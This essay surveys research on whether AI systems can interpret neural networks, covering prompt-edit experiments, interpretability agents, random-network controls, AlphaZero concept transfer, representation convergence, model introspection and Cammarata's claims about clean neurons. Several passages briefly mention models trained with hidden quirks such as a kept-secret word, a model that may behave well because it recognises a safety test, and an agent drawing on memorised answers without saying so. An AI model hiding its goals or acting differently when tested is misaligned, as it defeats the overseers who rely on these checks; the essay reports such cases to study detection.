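The model answered that randomNum(10, 2) gives whole numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually gives 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. An AI agent suspected that the names "max" and "min" were the cause. When it changed them to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 answers. Apparently the model had relied on the names instead of following the arithmetic.

An agent would run 5 to 15 edits like this on each odd answer, for a dollar or two in total. Experiments like these suit an AI very well because they are cheap, thousands can run in parallel, and anyone can check a result by repeating the experiment.

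Karvonen and colleagues used the edits to test whether tools that read activations help. They showed Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the model's behaviour. Opus worked either from the conversation alone or from the conversation and one of three tools. One tool listed the active patterns from a sparse autoencoder with their labels, and the other two were language models trained to describe activations in English.

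None of the tools helped. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they changed Opus's score on the Gemma questions by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the settings. They didn't help GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either. Claude Fable 5, a more capable model, adjusted the prompts and settings overnight and found no improvement. The tools usually picked up both what the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but hardly ever a causal link between them. One tool's English descriptions contained an explicit link for only 0.6% of the edits that made a difference.

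Barez and colleagues cite this study as evidence that current mechanistic tools give interpretability agents no clear gains. That claim is somewhat broader than the study supports, because all three tools read activations and none traced a circuit or analysed weights. Opus was also not allowed to change the activations or the prompt, because it could then have run the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict.

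This restriction points to a limit on what the tools are for. Someone who can rename the parameters and rerun the model can find out whether the names matter without looking inside. But if a model behaves well in a safety test and never mentions recognising the test, there may be no simple edit to the prompt that shows whether recognising it caused the good behaviour. The researcher then has to rely on evidence from inside the network, with no independent result to compare it with.

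### Checking as the bottleneck

Coming up with explanations may already be easy for AI. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which researchers had used an interpretability tool to find the cause of a strange behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data had paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. The team described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older models, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5. In every case, the published cause was among the model's first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts, and usually in all 10. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a frontier model will rarely need more than 10 to 100 guesses to get approximately the right explanation for an unexpected behaviour. The remaining work is to find out which guess is right.

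Automatic scores can help, but a good score may reflect something trivial. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a control on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They replaced the weights with random numbers, which erased everything the networks had learned. They trained sparse autoencoders on the original and the randomised networks, and had another language model label 100 patterns from each autoencoder. To score a label, that model used it to judge whether the highlighted words in a text had activated the pattern.

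On the model with 6.9 billion weights, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. The scores did measure something, because they fell to near chance in a control that gave each word a new random code every time it appeared. But a high score did not show that the network had learned anything.

A random network can have features that people can interpret, possibly because the same word always goes into it as the same numbers. Heap and colleagues speculate that random layers scramble this information but largely preserve it, which would let a sparse autoencoder recover it. If so, a label such as "the word *cat*" is correct for the random network, but it describes the text rather than anything learned in training. They also found, consistent with this account, that patterns in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of words, while those in the random networks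 kept responding to one word or a few.

An AI could easily adopt the remedy of running every analysis on a randomised copy as well and comparing the results. But other researchers had already made such a comparison in 2023 on single-layer networks, where the scores did distinguish trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues also found a wider gap between the two in their smaller models than in their larger ones. So a check that works on small networks can stop working on big ones, and the score alone doesn't show when this has happened.

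Researchers usually check an AI's explanation of a circuit by comparing it with one that human experts have published. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) did this for six circuits with an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent designed its own experiments and made about 14 tool calls for each part of a circuit. It agreed with the experts fairly often, but so did the same model when it received a fixed set of results and had to answer in one go. Running its own experiments may not have helped the agent much, or the comparison may have been too crude to show the benefit.

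The experts' explanations also have problems. Published work had labelled one part of a Pythia model a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the word before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues ran 150 ordinary texts through the model. The part attended most to the previous word in only 42% of cases. An agent scored against the published label would lose marks for rejecting it, even though that may be the better answer.

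Opus 4.1 may also have relied on memorised findings rather than its experiments. The best-known of the six circuits completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When Haklay and colleagues asked Opus 4.1 about this circuit, it listed the parts and their jobs without running any experiments, though it had given no sign of recognising the circuit while analysing it. GPT-5, which graded the answers, had also memorised the published account.

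Haklay and colleagues mixed scrambled data into the results of the agent's experiments to test whether it was using them. Its accuracy held up until more than 70% of the data was scrambled, then fell sharply. So the agent did use the results, though it might also have relied on memory when they were moderately noisy.

Haklay and colleagues also propose a check that needs no published answer. If two parts do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change what the network does. The check uses this to score how well someone has grouped the parts of a circuit by function, from −1 to 1. For the Mary-and-John circuit, random groupings averaged −0.28, the agent's averaged 0.03 and the experts' grouping scored 0.21. The check takes little enough compute to run on every circuit, but it only tests whether the parts belong together. Two agents could find the same groups, describe them in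 incompatible ways and get the same score. Haklay and colleagues call the check a proof of concept.

Checking an explanation can be cheap if an AI does it. In the study of prompt edits, a full investigation cost about $1.90, including 75 cents to ask an AI judge five times whether the experiments supported the explanation. Karvonen and colleagues think that asking once would probably have been enough. But it's hard to know how far to trust the judge, and running more copies of it doesn't help much with that.

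Suppose a judge is wrong about 10% of explanations. If three judges make mistakes independently and the majority decides, the verdict is wrong 2.8% of the time. If the judges are copies of one model and are all wrong about the same explanations, the verdict is wrong 10% of the time, however many copies vote. Barez and colleagues similarly point out that a model writing the explanations can repeat a systematic error across every feature it analyses.

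People can check a sample of the labels to estimate how common errors are, but most of the errors will remain. If 1% of the labels for GPT-2 XL are wrong, there are 3,072 wrong labels, and a 5% sample will contain about 154 of them. A 1% error rate is very good for naming, but one of the roughly 2,918 errors outside the sample could invalidate a guarantee that some behaviour never occurs.

The AI's advantage over humans (*M* in the opening formula) could therefore be in the thousands for labelling but modest for guarantees. It should be large for any explanation with testable predictions, because the AI can run the tests.

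### Networks with known contents

An AI might solve much of the checking problem by building thousands of networks whose contents it knows, testing its methods on them and keeping the methods that work. The 84 networks in Khan and colleagues' study are a small version of this. Since small networks train quickly, the work would split well among copies of the AI.

Enough tests of this kind would give strong evidence. Suppose a method explains 1,000 randomly chosen test networks without a mistake. If its true error rate were 0.3%, this would happen only about 5% of the time (0.997^1000), so the true rate is probably below 0.3%. A million tests without a mistake would lower this limit to about 3 in a million. A fast AI with many copies could gather evidence like this, which human researchers have never had for any of their methods.

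But the result holds only for networks like the designed test networks. Khan and colleagues also tried their agents on one circuit from an ordinary network, the circuit that Meta's Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. It has 10 parts, whose roles the researchers worked out by hand. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described 8 of them correctly and GPT-5.4 described 6. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had given the best descriptions on the designed networks, came last, with 1 right and 7 wrong. It often mistook activations that merely went along with the answer for ones that produced it. The ranking could easily change on another circuit, but for now, scores on designed networks are a poor guide to how well a model will describe ordinary ones.

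A related problem is that an AI that practised on a million behaviours planted by researchers might become excellent at spotting signs of planting but no better at explaining ordinary behaviour. The kinds of tool that did not help Claude Opus with naturally occurring behaviours had been useful in earlier studies, where researchers had trained a model to have a hidden quirk and asked an agent to find it. In one such case the model was keeping a word secret, and a good strategy was to see which concepts were active as it began its reply and pick one that appeared nowhere in the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that narrow training of this kind often leaves an out-of-place concept in the activations. In the randomNum case there was no such concept to find, because the cause was in the prompt.

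It could make the practice more realistic by training networks in the ordinary way on data it controls. It might leave all chemistry out of one network's training data, for example, and see whether its methods detect the gap. But it would then know only what the network had learned from, and very little about the mechanism that resulted. The trainers of the key-collecting AI in Salib's example knew its formula exactly and were still surprised by what it had learned to pursue. A superhuman AI could check all its answers on a compiled network, whose mechanism is fully known, but such networks aren't much like ordinary ones, on which it could check only some of its answers at best.

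Training thousands of small test networks takes little computing, but training one as large as a frontier model takes about as much as training the frontier model did. Small test networks can't fully replace large ones, because some checks fail only on larger networks. Thinking faster doesn't shorten the large training runs, so they may well belong to the slow share of the work that, by Amdahl's law, limits the overall speedup.

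Even with unlimited computing power, an AI can deliberately build into its test networks only mechanisms it can already describe. If an ordinary network computes something in a way the AI has no concept for, those test networks won't have prepared it for that.

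## Whether the interpreter shares the network's concepts

Jonas and Kording could record every transistor in their chip, but their methods had no way to represent a concept like "register", and more recordings would not have supplied one. Understanding a network likewise takes both work and the right concepts, whether or not the interpreter has words for them. Running faster and in many copies would let a superhuman AI do more work, but it would add concepts only slowly, by trial and error. So it matters a great deal whether the AI would start with the right ones.

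### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2019, had a theory about how networks' concepts change as the networks improve. Evan Hubinger described it, posting as evhub (2019), in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, and Olah commented that the summary was "pretty accurate". The theory has four stages, from the weakest models to the strongest:

- Simple models are easy to read. Linear regression, for example, multiplies each input by a number and adds up the results.
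- Somewhat larger models have confused concepts, because they lack the capacity to express the ones they need and make do with rough substitutes.
- Stronger models have crisp concepts that people recognise. Olah had found InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet.
- Beyond roughly human level, the concepts stay crisp but become increasingly alien to people.

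Hubinger himself added that the final drop in interpretability is "just an artifact of using a human overseer". He thought interpretability might keep rising or level off with a more capable overseer. A concept that is alien to humans is not alien to an AI that has learned it too.

The benefit of shared concepts depends on the network being read. An AI should have a growing advantage over humans in reading superhuman networks, but its better concepts may not help much with weaker ones. For example, an AI that understands decimals perfectly has no ready-made concept for the mixture of dates, Bible verses and decimals that made Llama misjudge the size of 9.11.

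In the own-level comparison, the AI reads a network near the top of its own curve. Humans reading today's networks are arguably near the top of theirs too, since those networks match people at many tasks. So Olah's theory suggests that, as far as vocabulary goes, the AI's task is about as hard as ours. A successor much more capable than the AI would lie beyond the top of the AI's curve, as a superhuman network lies beyond the top of ours.

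The evidence for the curve was thin. Daniel Filan pointed out in a later comment on evhub's post that image networks only appear to use near-human concepts, since nobody knew in detail how the networks construct them. When researchers search widely for the image that most activates a neuron, they often get a bizarre, unrecognizable picture.

Olah offered only "wild speculation" about the superhuman Go program AlphaGo Zero. He thought it must have abstractions that human players lack, but he hoped that people could understand them with effort. He expected superhuman abstractions to take more and more effort to learn, a less pessimistic prediction than the word "alien" suggests.

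### Teaching superhuman concepts to grandmasters

Chess offers a way to test this hope. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became far stronger than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and colleagues, 2022) still recovered many human chess concepts from its activations. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for the concepts that humans don't have.

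They started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. AlphaZero explores many possible continuations before it moves, so Schut and colleagues could compare the activations along the line it chose with those along lines it rejected. They treated a concept as a direction *v* in the space of activations, and searched for one that satisfied

*v* · *a*(chosen) ≥ *v* · *a*(rejected)

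at every step of the lines, where *a* stands for the activations and the dot measures how strongly the direction is present in them. (For concepts that AlphaZero was avoiding, the inequality runs the other way.) Among the directions that satisfied this, they preferred ones that used few neurons.

Most of the directions were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first showed an earlier version of AlphaZero example positions for each direction's concept, and kept the direction only if the examples taught that version to find the right moves in new positions. This removed 97.6% of the directions. They then kept only the directions that AlphaZero's games accounted for consistently better than human games did, which removed 27.1% of the remainder and left fewer than 2 in 100 of the original directions.

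Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts. Each first tried four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterward. All four improved, by between one and five puzzles each. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

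In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, where a black pawn could advance and chase it away, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly pointless detour draws the pawn forward, which exposes the black king. A few moves later, AlphaZero can give up its queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position, but only because that pawn has moved.

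The players may have improved partly because studying a dozen strange solutions made them look harder for strange moves, whether or not they learned the concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think players this strong already look hard for them. A control group that studied random AlphaZero games would have helped settle the question. They did include such a control for the AI student, which improved much less after training on random positions than after training on examples of a concept.

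Still, people can probably learn some superhuman concepts from very few examples. The study is much less informative about the hardest concepts, because the grandmasters saw only those that the earlier version of AlphaZero could learn from examples.

The grandmasters also learned to use the concepts even though no one could state them well. Schut and colleagues describe one as exploiting tactical weaknesses for strategic ends, and admit that this description may not capture it. Filan had complained that Go players changed their views by watching AI programs play and learned nothing from looking inside the programs. In the chess study, the researchers found the concepts inside the network, but the grandmasters still learned them by watching moves.

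### Do separate networks learn the same concepts?

A copy of AlphaZero shares AlphaZero's concepts. An AI that someone else trained on different data might not. However, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that networks represent things in increasingly similar ways as they improve, because their training data all comes from the same world.

A network turns each photograph into a long list of numbers, and it treats photographs with similar lists as similar. To compare two networks, Huh and colleagues took a photograph, found its nearest neighbours in each network, and counted how many neighbours the two had in common. If seven of the ten photographs closest to a beach scene are the same in both networks, the overlap is 70%. The method can also compare a vision model with a language model, if the vision model gets photographs from Wikipedia and the language model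 gets their captions.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more test tasks represented images more similarly. Language models that were better at predicting text also had representations more like those of vision models. Huh and colleagues suggest that a network that must do many tasks has fewer workable ways to represent the world, and that a larger network is more likely to find the best one. The findings fit the middle of Olah's curve, where stronger networks have proper concepts instead of confused ones.

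Measures of similarity between networks can overstate how much the networks agree. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that some common measures give higher scores to networks with more neurons per layer, even if the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also often report only the most similar pair of layers, which raises the scores of deeper networks because they have more pairs to choose from. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly matched items at random, for example by giving photographs the wrong captions, and counted only the similarity above the level that random matching produced.

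After the correction, most of the convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappeared. The overlap between nearest neighbours remained, though the distances to those neighbours did not match across networks. Overlap is a safer measure because chance contributes little to it. With 1,001 items and ten neighbours each, unrelated networks of any size would share on average only 1% of their neighbours (10 in 1,000). Overlap is also the measure Huh and colleagues had mainly used.

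Later work has not settled how far the agreement extends. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that, even after such corrections, the agreement extends beyond close neighbours to the overall pattern of relations, but is much weaker under stricter measures of distance. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the networks are converging towards.

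Two networks may treat the same things as alike and still work differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which covers language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, finds that most of the similarity is in how the models process the input, before they reach a decision. It compares this to mammals, whose brains detect edges in much the same way but plan movements very differently. A survey by Barez and colleagues comes close to the opposite conclusion, finding good support for the claim that networks learn similar algorithms and weaker support for the claim that they represent things in the same internal form. On either view, an AI can share a concept with a network without knowing how the network stores or uses it.

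Huh and colleagues also cite evidence that networks' representations increasingly resemble those in brains. If networks and brains converge on the same concepts, people should recognize the concepts in the strongest networks, which contradicts the last stage of Olah's curve. AlphaZero's concepts suggest that the hypothesis and the curve can both be partly right, since many are human chess concepts and some are not. An AI would then have a conceptual advantage over humans only where the network uses concepts that humans lack.

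### Explaining oneself and explaining another model

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can explain a network more easily when the two represent things in the same way. The main network they studied was Llama 3.1 8B. They took patterns that a sparse autoencoder had found in its activations and gave each one to a second language model, the explainer, as if the pattern were a word in the prompt. They trained the explainer to answer with the English label that an automated system had given the pattern.

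The table gives results for patterns outside the training set and for whole activations, which mix many patterns. The first score measures agreement with the existing label, and the second measures how well the explainer's description predicts where in a text the network will be active. Both scores are out of 100.

| Explainer | Single patterns | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (same model as the subject) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
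| Llama 3 8B (its predecessor) | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (its chat version) | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3 8B (another company's model) | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with a pre-trained converter | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without training, best of five tries | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The 70B model was the worst of the trained explainers, although it is nearly nine times as large as the subject and more capable. It did much better when Li and colleagues first trained a converter to translate the subject's activations into the 70B model's, so a good part of its difficulty came from differences between the two models' activations. On whole activations, even the untrained Llama 3.1 8B did better than the 70B model with its converter.

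Models closely related to the subject explained single patterns as well as the subject itself did. In a second experiment, with Gemma 2 9B as the subject, its chat version scored 57, Gemma 2 9B itself scored 43, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 34. The interpreter's similarity to the subject seems to matter more than whether it is the same model.

Li and colleagues also trained models to predict the results of experiments on Qwen3 8B. In the first, they replaced some of Qwen's activations with activations from another text. Qwen predicted exactly how its output would change 64% of the time, compared with 54% for Llama 3.1 8B trained to predict Qwen's output. In the second, they added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and asked how Qwen's answer would change without it. Qwen was right 83% of the time and Llama 58%. Without training, Qwen scored 5% on the first task and 9% on the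 second, so access to its own concepts was not enough for it to describe what it was doing.

### Self-knowledge or similarity

Some evidence suggests that models have an advantage in explaining themselves, sometimes called "privileged access". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations did so better than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that a model's own explanation of an answer helps others predict its behaviour more than an explanation by a model from another family, even a stronger one.

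However, *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that a model reading its own activations already works in the right representational space, while any other model has to learn a translation. This would explain the results of Li and colleagues without any special capacity for introspection. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites an earlier study of models' judgments about language, in which similarity between models accounted for most of the apparent advantage of self-reports.

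Some self-reports don't depend on internal access. In one experiment, a model correctly identified its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that the report followed the style of the text the model had written, which anyone could have read. Training can also teach a model to give correct reports that don't come from the internal signal they are supposed to describe. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) finds that ordinary training on self-reports produces this problem, called "causal bypass". Altering the signal during training fixed it, presumably because reports that ignored the signal were then wrong.

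There is also some evidence that models can access their own internal states. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers added a concept to a model's activations and the model sometimes noticed, without being trained to. They conclude that privileged access is possible for some tasks but not universal or reliable.

Similarity to the subject network would help a superhuman AI, because the AI can create it. It could train a copy of the network as an explainer, or train a converter as Li and colleagues did. A human researcher can do this too, but cannot take in the network's activations directly. The researcher gets an English description, which may lose concepts that English has no word for.

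These experiments don't show how well an AI would handle such concepts. The explainers learned from English labels, so a model that described an alien concept accurately could score worse than one that gave the nearest familiar label. The largest explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, is also a 2024 model and far from superhuman.

### Using a concept is not the same as finding it

An AI might share all of a network's concepts and still have no idea which weights implement them. Filan raised the same objection to Olah about people, who may be unable to find a network's concepts in the weights even if they would easily understand them. He pointed out that people use the concept of a dog every day, but neuroscientists can't recover its details from the wiring of a brain. Similarly, the grandmasters could play AlphaZero's ideas without being able to state them.

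A good reply is that a concept is much easier to investigate if you can already use it. Native speakers usually can't state the grammar rules of their language, but they can tell at once whether a sentence sounds right, and linguists work out the rules from these judgments. An AI that shared the network's concepts could similarly produce thousands of cases where a concept applies and thousands of near misses, then run the network on them. It could also consider explanations that an interpreter without the concept would never think of.

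Li and colleagues found that turning shared concepts into descriptions takes little training. With 0.8% of the training patterns, Llama 3.1 8B reached between 71% and 89% of its final scores. Qwen3 8B, whose final scores were lower, reached between 24% and 66% of them.

That training required patterns that a sparse autoencoder had already found and labels that another system had written. If no existing method can find a concept in the network, there are no examples to train on. Sharing concepts therefore helps an AI most with naming them, which it can already do faster than humans. It helps less with working out how the network computes something, which a guarantee would also require.

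### Shared blind spots

An interpreter that thinks like the network it studies may also make the same mistakes. Gemma misread the randomNum function because it relied on the names "max" and "min". An AI with the same habit would accept Gemma's answer and miss the error that needed explaining.

Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens in interpretability. The closest evidence is in *Convergence Without Understanding*, which finds that models' representations are most similar on hard problems, where their reasoning fails. Similar representations are therefore no sign of correct reasoning, though the finding doesn't show that the models fail in the same way.

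Experiments catch some shared mistakes. Anyone who runs randomNum(10, 2) enough times will see an 11, whatever they expected. But the AI has to think to run the experiment, and it has little reason to test an answer that looks obviously right. Li and colleagues warn that when the stakes are high, people should always check a model's descriptions of itself with more rigorous methods.

A better safeguard is to add an interpreter that thinks differently. Suppose a network has 100 flaws, and a closely related AI shares 30 of them. If the AI misses all 30 but finds 90% of the other 70, it finds 63 in total. Adding an unrelated interpreter that finds only half of all the flaws would raise the total to about 82, provided the two miss flaws independently. A second copy of the related AI could add at most seven, because it would miss the same 30.

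Interpreters that are worse at reading the network, including people and other companies' models, may therefore still be useful. Schut and colleagues note that humans also know things that machines don't. A superhuman AI that easily understood its own kind of network could still need outsiders to point out what it takes for granted, but it would first have to find a way to explain the network to them.

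## Whether larger networks are harder to read

A superhuman AI would probably run on a much larger network than the ones people study today. How much harder that network would be to interpret (*N* in the opening formula) depends on how many parts it has and how hard each part is to explain. A network with 100 times as many parts takes 100 times the work if each part is as hard to explain as before. If each part is five times easier to explain, the network takes 20 times the work.

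An AI can interpret a network with more parts by running more copies of itself, but parts that are harder to understand may require a more capable AI. In *New OpenAI Paper*, a forum discussion, one commenter worried that people would always need a larger model to interpret the one they have. Another replied that an interpreter must be capable enough to give useful explanations, but saw no obvious reason why larger networks would require more capable interpreters. If that's right, an AI that could explain one part of its own network could eventually explain every part, though the work of tracing how the parts combine would still grow much faster than the number of parts.

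### GPT-4 explains GPT-2

The OpenAI study that labelled the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL also measured how good the labels were and how this changed with size. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, summarise the method that Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*:

1. Run 50,000 texts through the subject network and pick the 20 that activate a given neuron most strongly.
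2. Show GPT-4 these texts with the neuron's activation at each token, and ask for a short explanation, such as "words related to Canada".
3. Give GPT-4 only the explanation and a text, and ask it to predict the neuron's activation at each token. This step is the simulation.
4. Score the explanation by the correlation between the predicted and the true activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall together exactly and 0 if they are unrelated.

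If the true activations on four tokens are 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the simulation predicts 0, 10, 0 and 0, the correlation is about 0.97, even though the simulation misses the small activation. A more demanding test replaces the network's real activations with the predicted ones and measures how much the output changes. This takes far more computing, so Bills and colleagues mostly relied on the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

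Most explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI admits most of these neurons are not very interesting. For 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, the explanation accounted for more than half of the variation in activation.

Explanation scores rose slowly as the explainer became more capable, but even GPT-4's explanations were worse than people's. Scores fell sharply as the subject network grew. Taken at face value, this is bad news for an AI trying to understand a network as capable as itself, because networks became harder to explain faster than explainers improved.

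But a score may be low because the neuron responds to many unrelated things, or to a single thing that is too complex for a short sentence or that people have no word for. It may also be low because GPT-4 overlooked a simple explanation. OpenAI suggested that its method did worse on larger models because later layers are harder to explain, but it didn't establish why later layers are harder. A better interpreter would find the simple explanations that GPT-4 missed, but it could not explain a neuron briefly if no short explanation exists.

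The explanations also covered only the text that activates a neuron, not what the neuron then does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences.

Two other studies from 2023 found smaller effects of size. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann and colleagues tested people instead of GPT-4. They showed each participant images that activated part of a network strongly and images that activated it weakly, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. Across nine vision models, neither larger networks nor larger training sets made the task easier. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, which was almost ten years old, and the latest seemed harder.

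In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum and colleagues studied how a large language model picks the right letter in a multiple-choice question once it knows the right answer. The model was DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights, more than 40 times as many as GPT-2 XL. Methods from small models worked without much change and narrowed the search to a small set of parts. Some of these parts seemed to find the letter by its place in the list, so that the third answer gets the third letter. When the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, this explanation held only in part. The methods for locating the right parts had scaled well, but understanding what those parts do was still difficult.

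### Superposition and the cat-and-car neuron

If neurons are hard to read because of superposition, it's not obvious whether a larger network should be easier or harder to read. It has more neurons, so it has less need to pack several features into each, but it also learns more features, which increases that need.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), from Anthropic and Harvard, showed that superposition can happen in networks small enough to understand completely. These networks stored extra features on top of one another when each feature was rarely present. This result leaves open whether superposition also explains the neurons of large networks, but there are several kinds of evidence that it does.

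In the OpenAI study, explanations of neurons in one layer of GPT-2 XL scored 0.147 on average. Bills and colleagues then searched for combinations of neurons that were easier to explain, and explanations of those averaged 0.718. This is what we would expect from superposition, in which combinations of neurons represent features. But the search adjusted the combinations to raise the score, so some improvement was inevitable.

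More evidence comes from the layer that produces a language model's output. It has to represent tens of thousands of tokens in a space of a few thousand dimensions, so the patterns for different tokens have to overlap. According to The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*, Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore checked this in open models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion weights. Every token had a pattern, the patterns overlapped, and the overlap halved each time the width of the model doubled. This is strong evidence that networks represent more things than they have dimensions, and that the overlap shrinks as they grow. But we can't infer much from it about whether a neuron deep inside the network has one role or several.

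The best-known evidence was a neuron in InceptionV1 that activates on both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers considered whether the two had something in common. *what are polysemantic neurons* describes how one would test whether the neuron detects sleekness, by generating many images that activate it and checking whether snakes and ferrets appear. In such experiments, only cats and cars appeared.

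In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposed a different common feature for the cat-and-car neuron, a V shape. A cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle both come to a point. The neuron also activates on fox faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes suppress it. Cammarata had started the OpenAI study and helped write the papers that made the neuron famous. He works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability work. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he saw the pattern in about five seconds, after thousands of hours of studying the model.

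The V shape also fits pool tables and bullet trains, which you wouldn't expect from a neuron for cats and cars. This makes it more convincing than a feature shared only by cats and cars, since it's easy to find something any two objects share once you know what they are. The old description isn't wrong, though. A revision of 30 October clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

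Cammarata also rejects the only published circuit he knows of that seemed to show superposition. In it, a car feature spread into a set of dog neurons, and he and Chris Olah had interpreted this as the network storing the car feature there for later layers to retrieve. He now says that no later layer retrieves it.

### How a neuron grows

Cammarata proposes an alternative to superposition that he calls recursive generalization. Early in training, a neuron detects one thing, and it later comes to detect related things as well. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step was related to the one before, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it mixed unrelated things.

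If a network packs features into the same neuron only because they rarely occur together, an interpreter who knows one of them can infer almost nothing about the others. The interpreter then has to untangle the whole layer first, for example with a sparse autoencoder. If the features are related, the interpreter can study the neuron directly and look for what connects them.

Finding the connection may take knowledge that few people have. In a frontier language model, Cammarata found a neuron that activated mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali and some web addresses in Base64 (a code that writes data as strings of letters and digits). The decoded addresses contained "pr" words, and the translated Bengali was also connected to "pr". A language model that reads Bengali and Base64 could see the connection immediately. Some neurons that look tangled to people may therefore be easy for a superhuman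 AI to understand, which would increase *M*, the AI's advantage over humans on the same network.

Broad knowledge can also mislead an interpreter. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic essay about Cammarata's work, imagines a neuron that activates on red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, and suggests that these are all things Italy produces. Someone who knows enough facts could probably find something that almost any five objects have in common. The explanation is useful only if it predicts a sixth object that activates the neuron, such as a racing bicycle, and rules out objects that come from elsewhere.

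Cammarata's most direct evidence about size comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but he reports that 99–100% were after he made ordinary improvements to the architecture, without changing the model's size or training data. He then trained versions over a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. A small version might have one neuron for cars in general, while a large version had separate neurons for many kinds of car.

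From this he argues that size helps. His argument has roughly four steps:

1. A network groups related things together, whatever its size.
2. With few neurons, the groups have to be broad. With more neurons, they split into narrower ones.
3. People recognise narrow groups more easily.
4. Each explanation limits what the neighbouring neurons could be doing, so the work gets easier as more of the network becomes clear, as with a jigsaw puzzle.

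The third step seems the most doubtful. A narrow concept like "sports cars" is easier to recognise than a broad one like "things that come to a point", but narrowness stops helping once the distinctions are finer than any that people make. Cammarata describes one language-model neuron that tracks how righteous someone feels when a cheap product outperforms a costly one, a narrow concept that few people would guess. Olah's conjecture about alien abstractions also predicts that networks eventually become harder for people to read again.

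Cammarata's retraining results also seem to conflict with those of Zimmermann and colleagues, who found newer vision models no easier to read than the original InceptionV1. His improvements may not be the ones that matter in those models, or he may have judged his networks more readable than participants' scores would show. Running Zimmermann and colleagues' image-guessing task on his retrained networks would help decide between these explanations.

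### From 1.7% to 90%

The figures that attracted most attention concern language models:

| Network | Year | Who or what judged | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2023 | GPT-4, on all 307,200 neurons | A short explanation that accounts for over half of the variation in activation | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2026 | Cammarata with newer AI tools, on a random sample of 500 neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
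| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | A preliminary audit at Goodfire | One main job for each pole of a neuron | About 90%, with 7% having two related jobs and 2–4% not yet understood |

The 70% figure comes from Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Chance alone could shift it by about four points either way, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

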